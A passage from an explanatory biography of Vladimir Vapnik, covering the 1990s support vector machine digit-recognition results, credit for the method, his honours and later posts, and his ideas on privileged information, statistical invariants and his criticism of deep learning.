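| 5 | 4.3% | 175 | about 10¹² |
| 6 | 4.2% | 185 | about 10¹⁴ |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | about 10¹⁶ |

From degree 3 to degree 7 the number of dimensions rises ten-billion-fold, but the error rate hardly changes. The classifiers did not simply memorize the 7,300 training examples, despite having so many free parameters. Chervonenkis's argument of June 1966 helps explain why. By that argument, the average error rate is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, whatever the dimension of the space. Here the ratio was below 3% for every classifier, and none had an actual error rate above 1.5%.

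People had an error rate of 2.5% on these digits, compared with 16% and 17% for two decision-tree programs and 6.6% for the best two-layer neural network. LeNet1, LeCun's five-layer network for reading digits, had an error rate of 5.1%, or about 102 errors on 2,000 images. The polynomials of degree 2 and above made 84 to 94 errors. Chance could account for much of this small lead over LeNet1, but the new method matched a specially designed network and took less time to train.

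The larger collection, from the US standards institute NIST, had 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. It was used in a two-week benchmark study, so Cortes and Vapnik had time to try only one kernel, a polynomial of degree 4, and used no preprocessing. Their support vector machine had an error rate of 1.1%. It was compared with a linear classifier, two neural networks (LeNet1 and the newer LeNet4), and a program that compared each digit with its three nearest neighbours among the training images. Law (2011), in *A Simple Introduction to Support Vector Machines*, also gives 1.1% for LeNet4, so the support vector machine tied with the best neural network.

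The benchmark's organizers found the tie remarkable because the support vector machine had no information about the geometry of images. It would have performed exactly as well if the pixels had been shuffled in the same way in every image, because that leaves all the scalar products unchanged. The LeNets relied on information about which pixels are neighbours. Cortes and Vapnik inferred that kernels with such information built in would do even better.

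LeCun remembers the contest differently. He says that support vector machines never really beat convolutional networks, the family that includes the LeNets, on the standard collection of digits, and that with generic kernels they fell far behind on harder images. He adds that the first commercially viable cheque-reading system, which AT&T and its partner NCR deployed in 1996, used a convolutional network. LeCun had a stake in the comparison because he designed these networks, but the 1995 results on the larger collection do not contradict him.

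### Who invented what

Most components of the support vector machine already existed in Moscow. Cortes and Vapnik date the optimal hyperplane to 1965 and cite Vapnik's 1982 book for it, though he and Chervonenkis first published it in 1973. The weighted sum and the scalar products go back to their 1964 paper, and the richer feature space to their 1974 book. According to Gammerman and Vovk, the only remaining step was to add the kernels that Aizerman's laboratory had already used in 1964. The two groups worked in the same institute, but neither took this step there.

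Guyon connected the two methods, and Boser wrote the program and tried the idea over Vapnik's objections. Vapnik supplied the margin algorithm, the theory and the suggestion of using products of features. Cortes and Vapnik then extended the method to data that no hyperplane can separate. LeCun divides the credit similarly, naming Guyon, Vapnik and Boser as the inventors and Cortes and another colleague, Chris Burges, as the people who refined the method. The 1995 paper cites none of Chervonenkis's publications, although its hyperplane derives from work he and Vapnik did together.

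How much the algorithm owes to the theory is also debatable. Vapnik's 1999 overview presents support vector machines as based on statistical learning theory. LeCun replies that they "do not naturally emerge from VC theory" but happen to be simple enough for the theory to yield specific results about them. He considers all such error bounds useless in practice, since people choose their settings by testing on examples held back from training. The chronology partly supports him, because the generalized portrait came first, and Chervonenkis's study of it led to the growth function and the VC dimension. But the theory explained why a machine with a billion dimensions could generalize, which gave researchers a reason to try one. The bound based on support vectors was also fairly informative on the postal digits, within a few percentage points of the actual error. It was looser on the larger collection,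 where the classifier for 9s had 2,765 support vectors among 60,000 examples. This gives a bound of 4.6%, but the actual error rate was only 0.63%.

### Books and honours

Vapnik presented the theory and the new method together in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995) and *Statistical Learning Theory* (1998). The BBVA Foundation counts more than 85,000 citations for the 1995 book. When AT&T split off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies in 1996, Vapnik's group stayed with AT&T, in what became the Image Processing Research Department of AT&T Laboratories. In 2001 he and three co-authors adapted support vectors to finding groups in unlabelled data, the problem he had first worked on with Lerner in 1962. He left AT&T in 2002.

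The main honours came after that. The US National Academy of Engineering elected him, almost certainly in 2006, for "insights into the fundamental complexities of learning" and for inventing practical, widely applied algorithms. The Franklin Institute dates the election to 1996, but Royal Holloway dates it to 10 February 2006, and KDnuggets (2006) lists Vapnik among that year's new members, with his later employer, NEC Laboratories.

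In 2008 Vapnik and Cortes received the Association for Computing Machinery's Paris Kanellakis Award for the support vector machine. Guyon and Boser did not share it. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy says Guyon received too little credit in the 1990s. In *Machine Learning's Arc Of History*, he calls her, along with Vapnik and Boser, "the brains behind support vector machines".

In 2012 the Franklin Institute gave Vapnik a medal for explaining how machines can learn from examples and for inventing widely used techniques. The same year the IEEE, an engineering association, gave him an award named after Frank Rosenblatt, whose perceptron he had set out to improve on in 1964. He also received the IEEE John von Neumann Medal for 2017. According to Columbia University, it was for "the development of statistical learning theory, the theoretical foundations for machine learning", and for support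 vector machines.

Guyon shared the next major prize, the BBVA Foundation's Frontiers of Knowledge Award in information and communication technologies, with Vapnik and the German computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf. The foundation announced the award on 19 February 2020 in *La Fundación BBVA premia a Isabelle Guyon, Bernhard Schölkopf y Vladimir Vapnik* (2020), though some lists date it to 2019. The bank BBVA credits Vapnik and Guyon with creating the support vector machine and Schölkopf with extending its range through kernel methods. Kernels were already part of the 1992 algorithm, but Schölkopf developed them much further. He had also trained the two-layer neural network that the support vector machine beat in the 1995 digit experiments. Boser was not among the laureates, but Guyon thanked him in her acceptance speech in September 2021 as one of her two greatest supporters.

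## Where has he worked since Bell Labs, and what does he say about deep learning?

Vapnik has often held several posts at once. In 1995, while he was still at Bell Labs, Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, appointed him professor of computer science and statistics. After leaving AT&T in 2002, he joined the machine-learning group at NEC Laboratories in Princeton, New Jersey, and in 2003 he added a post at Columbia University. Columbia University describes him as a professor since that year, but Columbia Engineering's *Vapnik Joins Computer Science* gives his starting position as senior research scientist at its Center for Computational Learning Systems.

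At NEC he worked on transduction, among other subjects, an idea he had introduced in the 1970s. In transduction, the machine labels a particular batch of new objects without first choosing a rule for all possible objects. For example, sorting today's envelopes may be easier than finding a rule for all future envelopes.

### Facebook AI Research

In November 2014 Vapnik joined Facebook AI Research, the laboratory LeCun had started to build the year before. VentureBeat's *Facebook's AI team hires Vladimir Vapnik* reported that he came from the University of London, though he had also been at NEC until that year. Both Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *IS Colloquium Biography* (2015) call him a consultant, so the headlines about a "hire" overstate the commitment.

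Facebook AI Research was a surprising place for him to work, since the laboratory specialized in neural networks. Dellinger recalls in *Facebook just hired the 'father of statistical learning'* that in 1995 Vapnik bet expensive dinners on two predictions. He won the first, that deep networks would still be a mystery in 2000, and lost the second, that nobody would be using LeCun's networks by 2005.

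According to Facebook's announcement, quoted in McNulty (2014), *Facebook's AI Team Snags Vladimir Vapnik, Co-Inventor of the Support Machine Algorithm*, Vapnik was writing a book and would work with the laboratory's scientists on conditional density estimation and privileged information, among other topics. The announcement named LeCun, Jason Weston and Ronan Collobert as old collaborators there. But ML Anthology's *Vapnik, Vladimir* lists five papers by him from 2015 to 2019, and he wrote four of them with Rauf Izmailov, who was not among them. The fifth, with David Lopez-Paz, Bottou and Schölkopf, is the only one with co-authors from Facebook.

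In 2016 Vapnik also joined Vencore Labs, now Peraton Labs. He seems to have left Facebook by November 2018, when the podcast host Lex Fridman, in *Vladimir Vapnik: Statistical Learning*, introduced him as a Columbia professor who had previously worked at Facebook. However, the csauthors.net index still listed both Columbia and Facebook as his affiliations in April 2024. The latest paper in that index, on support vector machines and memorization, dates from 2021. It is unclear whether he still holds any of these posts.

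### A teacher's comments

Privileged information is extra explanation that a teacher supplies with the training examples but that is unavailable when the machine is used. Vapnik originally called this kind of learning "master-class learning", after the lessons in which a musician offers students images and remarks instead of exact instructions. His example in the 2018 interview was a piano teacher who tells a pupil to play like a butterfly.

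Each training example now includes the object x, its label y and the teacher's comment x*. In digit recognition, x is the image and y might be "7". x* might be a comment that the writer was in a hurry and the top bar is almost missing.

To see how such comments can help, recall the slack in the soft-margin support vector machine, which measures how far an example may violate the margin. With 1,000 training images there are 1,000 slacks, and the machine can adjust each one separately. Suppose the teacher also gives every image a sloppiness score t between 0 and 1. The machine can then require that

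ξ = a + b·t,

which leaves two numbers to find instead of 1,000. It can excuse a sloppy 7 on the wrong side of the boundary, but it has much less freedom to excuse a neat one. After training, the machine needs only the image.

In theory, a teacher can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If some rule makes no errors, that number grows in proportion to 1/κ, where κ is the tolerated error rate, as in the 1963 bound. If every rule makes errors and the learner must come within κ of the best one, the number can grow in proportion to 1/κ². For κ = 0.01, these factors are 100 and 10,000. Vapnik argues that a teacher who revealed exactly how much slack each example needs would give the learner the 1/κ rate even on data that no rule separates. Real comments indicate the slack only roughly, so they reduce the number of examples by less.

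Vapnik tested the idea with a friend, a professor of Russian poetry. In a second interview with Fridman, *Predicates, Invariants, and the Essence of Intelligence* (2020), he recalled giving her between 50 and 100 images of digits and asking her to describe each one using only imagery from Russian poetry. He said that the machine learned much better with her descriptions, but gave no figures. The method requires somebody to write a description for every example.

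Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, linked this method to distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and others had developed for neural networks. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher" network. The combined method has three steps:

1. Train a teacher on the comments x* and the labels.
2. Record the teacher's score for each example, such as 0.95 for a clear 7 and 0.6 for a doubtful one.
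3. Train a student on the ordinary images x, using both the labels and the scores.

The student minimizes

(1 − λ)·(error against the labels) + λ·(error against the teacher's scores),

where λ sets how closely it imitates the teacher. With squared errors and λ = ½, the student aims for about 0.98 on the clear 7 and 0.8 on the doubtful one, although both have the label 1.

The two original methods serve different purposes. Lopez-Paz's thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), explains that Hinton's teacher receives the same images as the student, but its much larger capacity lets it learn intricate patterns from a large amount of data. Vapnik's teacher can be simple because its descriptions are rich, and it needs only a small amount of data.

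### Predicates and invariants

In his 2020 MIT lecture, *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, Vapnik said he had found a second principle of learning about five years earlier. The first, which he called the brute-force principle, is "give me more data, I will give better answer". The second, the "intelligent principle", is to use knowledge of the problem to discard unsuitable rules before choosing one.

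The machine looks for a function f(x) that gives the probability that object x belongs to the class. A predicate is any function ψ that measures some property of the objects, such as the symmetry of an image. The corresponding statistical invariant, as set out in *Learning using granularity statistical invariants for classification* (2024), a later paper that builds on the idea, is

(1/l) Σ ψ(xᵢ)f(xᵢ) ≈ (1/l) Σ ψ(xᵢ)yᵢ,

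where l is the number of training examples and yᵢ is 1 for members of the class and 0 for all others. The machine keeps only functions that satisfy this condition.

Suppose the task is to recognize 3s, and ψ measures how closely the top half of an image mirrors the bottom half.

| Image | Label | Symmetry | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neat 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sloppy 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
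| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The simplest predicate equals 1 for every image, so it requires the rule to predict the right number of 3s. Both rules pass because their values, like the labels, average 0.5. For symmetry, the labels give (0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4. Rule A gives 0.325 and fails, while rule B gives 0.4 and passes. But a rule that assigned 2/3 to both 3s and to the 8 would also pass, because an 8 is about as symmetrical as a 3. Excluding that rule requires another predicate, such as the number of closed loops.

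Vapnik often explains this with the proverb that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. The proverb uses three predicates. "Plays chess like a duck" is also a legitimate predicate, but it is useless because it excludes hardly any candidates. In the 2018 interview he added that a single labelled example can at best eliminate half the remaining functions, which is one bit of information. A good predicate can eliminate many more.

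He calls the theory "complete" because functions in a Hilbert space, the kind of space he works in, can approach a target in only two standard ways. In strong convergence, the average squared difference between the functions and the target goes to zero. In weak convergence, every averaged property of the functions approaches that of the target. According to Vapnik and Izmailov (2019), in *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory*, classical methods use only the strong kind, and using both can make learning much faster. Their method minimizes

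Σᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))(yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

among the functions that satisfy the invariants. The numbers Vᵢⱼ depend on where the examples lie, which ordinary least squares ignores. For functions built from a kernel, the problem has an exact solution that a computer can find with matrix calculations.

In the MIT lecture, Vapnik told a questioner that more predicates mean less overfitting, because each one shrinks the set of functions. That would be safe with the true averages, but the machine has only averages over the training set. In the example above, adding the loop predicate leaves one possible set of outputs, 1 for each 3 and 0 for the other two images. These are the training labels, so a machine that had memorized them would pass every test. The same happens on any training set once there are as many independent predicates as examples. The method therefore depends on finding a few good predicates.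 Vapnik hoped that 60 examples per class would make the averages reliable enough, but acknowledged that this still needed bounds.

The early experiments showed modest gains. Vapnik's colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 digits, 100 of each kind, and its error rate fell from 3.1% to 2.9% when they added the predicate that equals 1 everywhere. Predicates based on the wave patterns in an image helped further. Vapnik then set the challenge of matching the 0.5% error rate that deep networks achieve with 60,000 digits, using only 600.

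Statisticians also knew part of the idea. *A Maximum Entropy Copula Model for Mixed Data* (2021) points out that Vapnik's invariants are what other researchers call moment constraints, and that a 2012 paper had already raised how to find informative predicates. It quotes Vapnik and Izmailov's view of what remains: "The choice of predicate functions reflects the intellectual part of the learning problem."

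### "Brute force"

In October 2015, while he was a consultant at Facebook, Vapnik criticized deep learning at a conference in Berlin. Zachary Lipton, a deep-learning researcher who attended, described the talk in KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015). By Lipton's account, Vapnik said that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not, and that the devil had always appeared to him as brute force. He acknowledged that deep learning solved practical problems impressively, but felt that it and big data had an element of brute force. He compared the study of learning to building a Stradivarius, and practical engineering to playing the violin, which a violinist can do beautifully without understanding how the instrument works.

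Lipton didn't accept that deep learning is necessarily brute force. He had argued that experiments on plenty of data can validate many methods that have no mathematical guarantee in advance. But he agreed that if an algorithm needs a gigantic training set for something it should be able to learn from hundreds of examples, researchers may be missing something basic about learning.

Vapnik was harsher in the 2018 interview, where he called deep learning "fantasy". "Mathematics does not know neurons," he said, and a deep network is just a piecewise linear function, one made of many flat pieces. He also cited the representer theorem, which he took to show that the best solution is a network with a single layer. The theorem shows this only for a particular problem with a kernel chosen in advance. It does not compare that solution with a deep network, which learns its own features from the data.

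In 2020 Vapnik told Fridman, "I'm not against neural network," but objected that engineers design the networks' structure by hand without saying which invariants it should preserve. He made an exception for LeCun's convolutional networks, which he regarded as using one good predicate, that a digit moved slightly to one side is still the same digit. He thought nobody had added anything as clear in the 25 years since.

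The success of large networks is also a problem for his own theory. Standard image networks can learn randomly assigned labels, so their VC dimension is huge and the classical bounds guarantee practically nothing. Yet when the labels are correct, the same networks do well on new images. VC dimension alone therefore cannot explain why these networks generalize, though this doesn't refute Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorems, which concern guarantees for every possible source of examples. Vapnik told Fridman that critics had long ago dismissed his work as a worst-case theory and promised a theory of real cases, which had still not appeared.

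### Fewer examples

Vapnik's most persistent complaint about deep learning is the amount of data it uses. At New York University in May 2018, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture*, he argued that learning machines need smart ways of analysing data more than they need big data. He quoted a Japanese proverb that one day with a great teacher is better than a thousand days of study. He thinks the number of examples a learner needs shows how much it already understands. In his view, matching the record in digit recognition with 100 times fewer training digits would require real insight into images.

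But some good rules may be too complicated to learn from a few examples. In an interview in about 2008, Vapnik described a problem of classifying forests in which 15,000 examples gave 85–87% accuracy and 500,000 gave 98%. He concluded that the world is not always simple. His later hope that a few predicates will be enough is hard to reconcile with that result, unless somebody finds predicates that improve accuracy as much as the extra 485,000 examples did.

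Large networks can also learn a new task from a handful of examples if they have already trained on a lot of other material. Whether this meets Vapnik's challenge depends on whether the earlier material counts toward the number of examples. He told Fridman that a learner "must know something more than digits" to succeed with so few, and earlier training is one way to acquire that knowledge, though it still takes far more data than a child needs.

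### What he means by intelligence

Vapnik distinguishes imitating intelligence from understanding it. He attributes the first goal to Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Vapnik considers imitation useful engineering. He thinks researchers who want to understand intelligence need to explain how a good teacher comes up with the right predicate, and he said in 2018 that people had not even started.

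He believes that a few predicates may be enough to describe a great deal. His example is Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who in 1928 described the plots of folktales using 31 basic elements, such as the hero leaving home. Others later applied the scheme to films and television. Vapnik also wanted to collect the words that critics use to describe music and look for predicates in them that might help a machine recognize digits. When Fridman pointed out that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had analysed stories differently, Vapnik replied that it didn't matter which set of elements was right, as long as one existed. But finding a small set for stories is weak evidence that there is one for images.

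In 2018 he also speculated that intelligence might lie partly outside individual people, since mathematicians often make the same discovery independently. One of his examples, Sauer's lemma, is a poor one because Sauer's question may have come from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's own announcement.

Deep learning's achievements are the strongest argument against Vapnik's view. When Fridman asked him about AlphaGo, a program that used neural networks to beat the best human players at the board game Go, he answered, "That means that it's not very difficult problem." By that standard, no achievement could count in favour of deep learning, because success would always show that the problem was easy. His answer became much harder to defend in 2026, when deep-learning systems were producing computer-checked proofs of open mathematical problems.

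Those proofs make one of Vapnik's doubts less convincing. In 2020 he said he didn't think a machine could discover good predicates, because there are infinitely many to choose from. The only automatic method he had proposed was to look for a region where the current rule breaks an invariant, add a predicate for that region and solve the problem again, and he called this "brute force" too. A mathematical proof also requires finding a few useful ideas among endless possibilities, and the systems can do that, although these ideas are not predicates in his technical sense. The proofs don't show that the systems learn from few examples, and they can't settle whether intelligence should mean solving problems or, as Vapnik prefers, finding the ideas that make them solvable.

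Vapnik did not discuss possible dangers from AI in either interview with Fridman or in the MIT lecture, but his silence is not evidence of what he thinks about them.
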